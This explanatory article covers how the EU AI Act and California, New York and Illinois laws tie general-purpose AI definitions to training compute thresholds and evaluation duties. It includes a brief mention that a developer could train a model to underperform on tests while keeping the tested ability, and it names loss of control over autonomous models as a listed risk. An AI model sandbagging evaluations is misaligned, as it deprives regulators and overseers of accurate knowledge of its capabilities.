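# How laws link definitions of general-purpose AI, compute thresholds and evaluation duties

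## What does a law link when it ties a definition to a compute threshold and an evaluation duty?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most powerful AI models in several steps, as do laws from 2025 and 2026 in California, New York and Illinois. Each law defines a class of broadly capable models, picks out the largest by the amount of computation used to train them, and requires the companies behind those models to assess, test or report on them. These steps depend on one another, so anyone checking whether a given model needs testing has to work through them in order.

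### The technical terms

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train the model. Most of those operations involve floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions and very large values, so the common unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US state laws' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

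These figures are totals, though they are easily mistaken for speeds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), is the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler do the conversion for Nvidia's A100, a widely used chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, which is 1,000 chips running for a year or 53,000 chips running for a week.

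Specialists also confuse total operations with operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out the "FLOPs" in US bills as floating-point operations "per second". On that reading, a threshold of 10^26 would describe a machine with some 320 billion A100 chips, and no developer would ever meet it. The confusion is somewhat understandable, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one threshold for total training operations and another for computing clusters, whose capacity was measured in operations per second.

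Developers first pre-train a model in a single large run on broad data, which gives it general knowledge. The result is a foundation model, which they can adapt to many tasks. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on narrower data, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for better answers) and practice in using software tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, and over time can take far more than training did, but a training compute threshold does not count this use.

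Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers may give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems, or try to make it misbehave, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. Evaluation tests the model itself, whereas compute measures an input to building it. Compute is easy to measure and available early, but it is a crude guide to risk. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that it should be used to select models for closer evaluation. The results should then help determine which safeguards the developer needs.

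### The chain as a rule

A law built this way is a conditional statement:

If a model meets definition D and its training compute is greater than T, and its developer meets any size test S, the developer must carry out evaluation duty E by time t, and authority A checks that it does.

Not every law includes every element. The EU AI Act, for example, does not consider a company's revenue when classifying it, so a small company with a large enough model falls into the same category as a very large company.

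Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, is subject to an invented law that requires developers to publish a summary of their safety tests before release. The law sets the compute threshold T at 10^26 operations and S at $500 million in annual revenue. Larkspur trains a chatbot on a broad range of text, which satisfies the definition D. Training uses 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second in practice, for 60 days (about 5.18 million seconds). The total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above T. Larkspur's revenue last year was $620 million, which is above S. Larkspur must therefore publish the summary, and the attorney general can enforce the law if it releases the chatbot without one.

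Changing any one of three facts would remove Larkspur's duty. If it had stopped the run after 57 days, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^25, too low for the duty to apply. If its revenue had been $480 million, it would have had no duty for the same chatbot. And if it had spent all 60 days training a system that can only transcribe speech, D would fail and the other two questions would not arise.

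### What lawmakers choose at each link

A broad definition covers many models that raise no concern and relies on the compute threshold to exclude them. A narrow one spares their developers the trouble, but may exclude a dangerous model before its compute is considered. The EU's definition is broad and based on what a model can do. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53 is based more on how the developer made the model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

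Neither law defines "wide" numerically. For the EU, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test based on a much lower compute figure and on the kinds of output a model can produce. A model that passes this test must still meet the definition. In one of the Commission's examples, a speech transcription model passes on both counts but falls outside the class because it only does transcription well.

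The simplest compute threshold is a fixed line. Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer cannot exempt its model by showing that it is harmless, and state officials cannot extend the definition to a smaller model that looks dangerous.

The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption, so the classification applies automatically but the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) can contest it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider may argue when it notifies the Commission that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines place the burden of proof on the provider and hold it to its duties while the argument is pending. They also don't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. Without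 that rule, a provider could cite its own risk controls as grounds for no longer maintaining them.

In designation, an authority examines a particular model and decides whether to put it in the regulated class. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. A panel of scientists can prompt the decision with an alert. The provider's extra duties start when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months.

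If the compute threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption, a developer can argue that a model above it should not be covered. A designation power lets the state add models that fall below the threshold but should be covered, though this works only as well as the state's search for them. A fixed threshold with neither mechanism leaves both kinds of error in place until the legislature amends it. However, it gives developers certainty because they can tell from their training plans whether the law covers their models, and the state needs no staff to hear arguments or look for models to designate.

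Lawmakers must also decide whether they are regulating a model or a company. The EU classifies models, and a provider's duties depend on each model's classification. California starts with the model but reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York first defined a large developer by compute, then switched to California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* recounts. A revenue test protects small firms, but a start-up with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a model above the compute threshold and still escape the heavier duties. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this by using a threshold based on the model's training cost. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* puts that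 threshold at $100 million.

Laws also differ in when a duty attaches, which can be when training starts, when the company notifies an authority, or when it releases the model. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, because companies plan their compute in advance. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but its transparency report is due only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party.

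An early duty gives the authority warning but little evidence, because the company can only forecast what the model will do. A duty tied to release applies when there is a finished model to test, but it doesn't cover the period before release, when the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

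### How evaluation duties grow stronger

"Evaluation duty" covers obligations of very different weight. From the lightest to the most intrusive, they run as follows.

1. Disclose how you test. The developer publishes its method. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it determines whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. The state does not choose the tests. It does require the developer to comply with what it has written, so a promise to test becomes an obligation to test.

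2. Carry out tests. Here the law itself demands the evaluation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, reproduces the EU wording: providers must evaluate their models under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing.

3. Submit results. The findings leave the building. Under the 2023 US executive order companies had to share red-teaming results with the federal government. California's internal-use summaries, due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, are a milder version, since the state receives a digest of the assessment and not the underlying data.

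4. Accept an independent audit. An outside body checks the developer's work. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the engrossed bill (the text as one chamber passed it), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has large developers hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the outcome, and the auditor sees unredacted documents.

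5. Accept testing by the state. Officials, or experts they appoint, examine the model themselves. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives this power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how far the access can go: to the model's weights (its trained parameters), to its source code, and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can even order the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

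A law can skip steps. The EU Act provides for testing by the state but, as CSIS points out, does not itself require third-party evaluation. An audit does not necessarily involve testing a model either. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is a real improvement on self-reporting, but the auditor examines compliance with the statute, so a developer whose framework calls for rather weak tests could run them faithfully and receive a clean report.

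The stronger duties are also hard to get through a legislature. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was removed before the bill was signed. California's bill added such a requirement in July 2025, but the final text left it out.

### Why early mistakes cost the most

The rule joins its conditions with "and", so if a model falls even slightly short on one of them, neither the evaluation duty nor anything that follows from it applies. Suppose that developers judge each of the three conditions correctly nine times in ten, and that their errors are independent. They would then recognize the evaluation duty for only about 73 of every 100 models that the law ought to cover, however good the evaluation rules are.

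Such errors also tend to stay hidden. A company that wrongly decides its model is not general-purpose, or that miscounts its operations, sends no notification, so the authority may not know that one is missing, whereas a company covered by mistake will complain. In the EU, if the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties date from the moment the model met the condition. This is only a partial remedy, because it comes too late for tests that should have been run before release.

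By the same logic, lawmakers can narrow a law without changing its duties. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the concessions that lawmakers made to opponents of SB 53. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The last two changes reduced the number of companies subject to the remaining duties without changing the text of those duties.

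It is therefore important that the early links are hard to get wrong. California has written that aim into its statute. When the state's technology department gives its yearly advice on updating the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Last year's revenue meets all three criteria well. Training compute is predictable because companies plan their runs, though an outsider may need help from whoever supplied the chips to confirm the figure. Generality is the hardest to settle in advance. Hardly anyone would dispute that a large chatbot is general, but for a big model with a specialised purpose, this question could decide whether the law applies.

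## Why did lawmakers choose training compute, and where did the numbers come from?

Developers often find out what an AI model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. The most direct way to regulate dangerous models would be to test every model and place duties on those that prove dangerous, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers it too late to act after training or release, because someone could already have stolen the model or used it to cause serious harm. Governments wanted a warning sign they could check earlier, and in late 2023 both the United States and the European Union chose training compute.

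### From compute to harm

The case for compute starts with how accurately a model predicts text. Researchers measure this by the model's loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions, preferably on text that it did not see in training. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that describe how loss falls as compute rises. In a simple form, the relationship is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

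Here C is training compute, L₀ is the error that remains no matter how large the training run is, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from data. If b is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the error above L₀, while doubling compute removes only about 3%. Since the improvement depends on the factor by which compute grows, it makes sense for lawmakers to think in powers of ten.

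The formula assumes that developers use their compute efficiently. The Institute for Law and AI's article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, notes that scaling laws also describe the best balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A developer that enlarges the model without adding enough data will waste some of the compute.

There is good evidence that language models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, reproduces data on 231 models that clearly show this pattern. Loss is less closely linked to useful abilities. According to the study, compute helps predict a model's overall performance across many tasks, but does not reliably predict its performance on any single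 task.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as training compute increases. The Institute for Law and AI's article gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers can make gradual improvement look abrupt. According to the article, however, exact answers are often what matters in practice. Sudden jumps make compute a worse predictor of any particular ability, but they also give regulators a reason to look hardest at the largest models, which are the most likely to show abilities nobody has seen before.

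More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures also matter more. The EU adopted this reasoning in the AI Act, writing in an explanatory paragraph that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). However, Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many malicious actors there are, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. The same model could therefore be dangerous one year and fairly harmless a few years later.

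Compute is thus three steps away from harm, and every step adds error. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still support using it, largely because of its practical advantages.

### Why compute suits a statute

Training compute is a single number that developers can calculate from a model's design or from their chip records. It also means the same thing from year to year, whereas benchmarks soon become too easy for new models. Data quality is harder to use as a measure because it has many dimensions. Companies plan their training runs, so they can estimate compute beforehand and take precautions from the start of training. Heim and Koessler give strong cybersecurity as an example, since a thief could steal the model before anyone has finished testing it.

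Outsiders can check the figure too. Cloud companies already bill their customers for chip-hours, so they could help confirm a developer's total without seeing the model's design or its data. To test a model's abilities, outsiders would need much closer access to it.

Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to measure, but cutting training compute without changing methods produces a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. Some evasion is still likely, according to the Institute for Law and AI's article. For instance, companies might find creative ways to count their operations or move training to data centres in countries with lighter rules.

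The remaining advantage is that compute costs money, so a high threshold should spare small companies and universities. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumes Nvidia H100 chips that can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% efficiency and cost $2 an hour to rent. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark adds 50% for faults and failed runs, for a total of about $104 million, or $10.4 million for a run of 10^25.

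Heim and Koessler get almost the same figures, $70 million and $7 million, before any allowance for faults. Both calculations leave out staff, and the real cost of developing a model can be far higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. A company that reaches either threshold is therefore unlikely to be short of money for tests.

This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of 10^26 operations will cost as much after seven years as a run of 10^25 does at the start. Many more developers could then afford to cross an unchanged threshold.

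### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter, selecting models for closer evaluation but not determining their safeguards. They reason that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and less final consequences. Reporting to the government or running a round of tests places a relatively small burden on the developer of a harmless model. An order to withhold the model would be a much larger burden, so it should rest on better evidence than a count of training operations.

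Heim and Koessler make an exception for some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft. A law may require these as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if testing shows that they are unnecessary. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can, and a biased hiring tool causes harm because of how an employer uses it.

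Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although platforms do not suddenly become harmful at that size.

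The Institute for Law and AI's article reaches the same conclusion from a legal perspective, describing a compute threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, not an end in itself. It also argues that compute could matter in court even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a judge might have to decide whether a developer could have foreseen the harm its model caused. Scaling laws are public knowledge, so a developer that used an exceptional amount of compute would find it harder to argue that it didn't expect the model's abilities. A company that publicly promises more security for more powerful models could also face a false advertising claim, in which its training compute would be evidence of what it had promised.

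These legal uses are still speculative, but they are consistent with the filter argument. In each, a court or agency would weigh compute alongside other evidence.

### The executive order and 10^26

The United States was the first country to put a compute threshold into force. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a Korean War-era law to require information from companies. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

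Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about current or planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their red-team tests. The order did not require them to run those tests, but Heim and Koessler expected it to have much the same effect as a testing requirement, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

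The order does not explain its numbers, but 10^26 had already been proposed. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the EU negotiations, quotes a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues on managing the risks of frontier AI. That paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Other proposals at the time sought a threshold above the training compute of any model already in use, and suggested 10^26 or 10^27.

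The natural reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but Belfield puts it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one-fifth of the order's general threshold of 10^26. The order therefore covered none of the leading models at the time. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold as of July 2024.

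Supporters defended this gap as deliberate. In September 2024, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story, reported that the people behind such rules wanted to separate existing models from a next generation that could be more powerful. They admitted that the number was an imperfect starting point. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced California's SB 1047 with the same threshold, wrote that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the threshold excluded models known to be incapable of critical harm. On this account, 10^26 marked the limit of what people had tested rather than a level at which anyone had observed danger.

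The biological threshold is harder to justify, although the worry behind it is reasonable because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. The Institute for Law and AI's article describes how researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

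But the reasons for using compute are weaker in biology. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not firmly established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and that data quality matters much more for them. These tools also need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford, so the threshold no longer singles out rich companies. It is also hard to decide how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological, and to check a developer's answer.

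The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, with 10^26 and 10^23 applying until then. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to implement the reporting duties. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and the new administration ordered a review of the actions taken under it. The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order because California had already used it in SB 1047 and later used it again in SB 53.

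### The EU and 10^25

EU lawmakers turned to compute thresholds late in their negotiations over the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 with narrower systems in mind, but after ChatGPT's success from late 2022, lawmakers had to decide how to treat general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. By December 7, 2023, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), a compromise text automatically classified models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as systemic. Negotiators reached a political agreement a day later.

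*EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* describes how Commission officials explained the choice to reporters soon afterwards. They had picked 10^25 to capture roughly the frontier models that existed at the time, and they believed the scientific literature supported this. They would not promise that the threshold covered GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, since the companies themselves would have to measure their compute. They also denied having written the rules with particular companies in mind.

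This explanation fits the rest of the Act, which also uses the most advanced models as its standard. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it was at twice the threshold. Still, lawmakers set the threshold loosely. Erben, Negele and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, say only that lawmakers "likely" chose the number to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

The thresholds compare as follows.

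| Threshold | First used in | Compared with GPT-4's estimated compute | Models above it in July 2024 | Cost of a run on Clark's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, mainly biological data | US order, October 2023 | 1/200 | One, by estimate | About $100,000 |
| 10^25 | EU agreement, December 2023 | 1/2 | Inflection-2, by its developer's report; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others, by estimate | $10.4 million |
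| 10^26 | US order, October 2023 | 5 times | None reported | $104 million |

The EU and US thresholds reflect different purposes, and Heim and Koessler see a case for each. A threshold above the frontier concentrates on the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss some that are already risky. A threshold at the frontier lets a government check companies' assurances about the models they are selling now, but it also covers more developers, some of whose models will turn out to be harmless.

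In practice, the US and EU thresholds were close together. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to research cited in the Institute for Law and AI's article. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The US order was therefore aimed at models that companies would build fairly soon, and the EU threshold was bound to cover more and more models unless the Commission raised it.

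Critics immediately disagreed about whether the EU threshold was too high or too low. Hacker (2023), in a statement on the deal, thought 10^25 too high because it would cover only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others. Hacker also cited a study by The Future Society, a policy group, which estimated compliance costs at about 1% of development costs even for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. If that estimate is right, concern for smaller developers was a weak reason to set the threshold so high. In March 2024 Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, because many, probably including France's Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run.

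Germany's AI association argued that compute was a poor test of risk because developers were moving towards smaller models that needed less hardware (KIBV, 2023). It thought the Act's other criteria, such as the number of business users, would last longer but were too vague for companies to plan around.

### Hooker's objection

In a July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for treating compute as a proxy for risk. She argued that the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing, so a threshold that seems sensible when lawmakers adopt it may soon be obsolete. She concluded that compute thresholds "as currently implemented" were likely to fail to reduce risk.

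Better training methods are the main reason that the compute needed to reach a given ability changes. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after two and a half years developers need only a tenth as much compute to reach the same ability. A model that would have required 10^26 operations when President Biden signed the order would need about 10^25 by the spring of 2026, and would have fallen below the order's threshold.

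Heim and Koessler cite Hooker and agree that compute is a crude measure, but they argue that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold in these laws. The threshold is a filter. It has to exclude the great majority of models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and leave a group small enough for developers and officials to examine properly, which does not require an accurate measure of risk. If a harmless model is left in that group, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork, and the tests can show that nothing more is needed.

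The same reply applies to a complaint from Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under the executive order, a company could have trained that model, but it would have had to tell the government about it and share its test results.

The filter argument is much less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because no closer look follows to correct the mistake. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that a widely used product built on a smaller model could do considerable harm without triggering California's proposed scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these cases to other laws, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Erben, Negele and colleagues add that companies have tended to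 put their efficiency gains into larger models. The newest abilities should therefore continue to appear first in the largest training runs, even as older abilities come to need less compute.

That is a good reason to use compute to find the next dangerous model, but a compute threshold does little to track a dangerous ability once smaller developers can reproduce it. To keep track of it, regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, which would bring in start-ups and universities and give officials more models than they could examine. If they raised the threshold to keep the number manageable, they would miss models with abilities that had worried them a few years earlier. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and do not claim to resolve it. In 2025, Heim, Erben, Negele and Sevilla recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the lower figure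 had come to include older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

Hooker's objection therefore applies most strongly to a law that relies only on a fixed threshold. It applies less to a law like the EU Act, which lets officials change the threshold or add a model that falls below it. How much less depends on how quickly the link between compute and ability is weakening. Erben, Negele and colleagues already found it weakening as developers moved more of their effort beyond pre-training.

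## How does the EU AI Act decide which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk?

The EU AI Act sorts models in two stages. A provider first works out whether its model is a general-purpose AI model, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. If it is, the provider must then work out whether it is also a systemic-risk model, which adds duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The compute figure is 10^23 FLOP for the first stage and 10^25 FLOP for the second.

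The two figures differ in legal weight. The higher one is in the Act itself, while the lower one comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The definition of a general-purpose model

The European Commission's text of Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks. Other developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition applies whether the provider sells access online or offers the model as a free download. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market.

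The article also mentions self-supervision at scale, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, without human labels. General-purpose models are typically trained this way, but the wording ("including where") does not make it a requirement.

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but impose no duties of their own, describe general-purpose models a little more concretely. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as general. Recital 99 cites large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

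### The 10^23 test

The Commission decided it could not list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do. It wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, and chose an "indicative criterion". Under this criterion, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text.

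Compute replaces Recital 98's parameter count because it combines model size with the amount of training data. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission considers this amount of compute typical for models of that size trained on large datasets.

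The first draft set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after the public consultation. Several models in its reference list had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The change matters for small commercial models. A billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft figure but well below the final one. Its provider could still face an argument from Recital 98 that 2 trillion tokens is a large amount of data.

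The Commission included models that generate language because, according to the guidelines, they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual content on request, though it accepts that their range is usually narrower.

The guidelines apply the test to a series of hypothetical models.

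| Hypothetical model | Training compute | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, since it produces speech | No, if it can only make music |
| Tool that sharpens low-resolution images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
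| Chess or video game player | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, if it can only play |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, if it can only model weather |

The image-sharpening example is slightly odd because the test covers models that generate images from text, while such a tool starts from another image. The Commission still counts it as meeting the test, then excludes it for being narrow.

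In each of these examples where the test and the final answer differ, the model passes the test but does not meet the definition. The guidelines also allow for a model that fails the test but is still general enough to count, but they give no example. A provider with an unusual model below 10^23 FLOP therefore has little guidance on whether it counts as general-purpose.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

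For the second stage, Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a developer releases a model that surpasses the most advanced ones. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the level is not fixed.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers,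 gives examples such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, losing control of autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, which seems a strange way to measure a threat to public health. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider two readings of this requirement. A narrow reading covers only economic effects, so mass discrimination, for instance, would be hard to count because the commercial damage may be indirect. They prefer a broad reading, in which the EU market includes the rights and rules that shape it. The definition offers some support for this, since it lists harm to fundamental rights among the possible causes of a market impact.

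### Two routes into the stricter class

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose AI model counts as a systemic-risk model if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Point (b) covers models whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent to those in point (a).

Under Article 51(2) in the European Commission's text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to satisfy point (a). In principle, a model can also satisfy point (a) without crossing this threshold.

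In practice, this is unlikely to happen without action by the Commission. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition in point (a). But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, the guidelines limit this duty to models that meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold or a related compute rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A provider that matches the best models using only 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have no duty under the guidelines to notify the Commission, even though its model appears to meet point (a).

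Point (b) is the remedy for such cases. The Commission must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces from Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example, and the state of the art for each kind;
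- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight the criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. Still, the European Commission notes in its advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

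Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about a model's impact on the market, which the Commission considers alongside the other criteria. It does not by itself classify the model as posing systemic risk or require the provider to notify the Commission. A popular model of average ability might still enter the systemic-risk class through its reach alone. Recital 111 supports this reading because it treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65) weighs against it by requiring every systemic risk to be specific to those capabilities.

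### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

In its notification, due within two weeks, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations.

A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it continues to develop the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a later upgrade adds to the total. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and has no duty to notify. A year later it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period begins once the company knows the total will cross the threshold, even if the extra training has not started.

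With its notification, the provider can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can try to show either that the model falls short of the most advanced models or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. Under the guidelines, safeguards do not count as such a reason.

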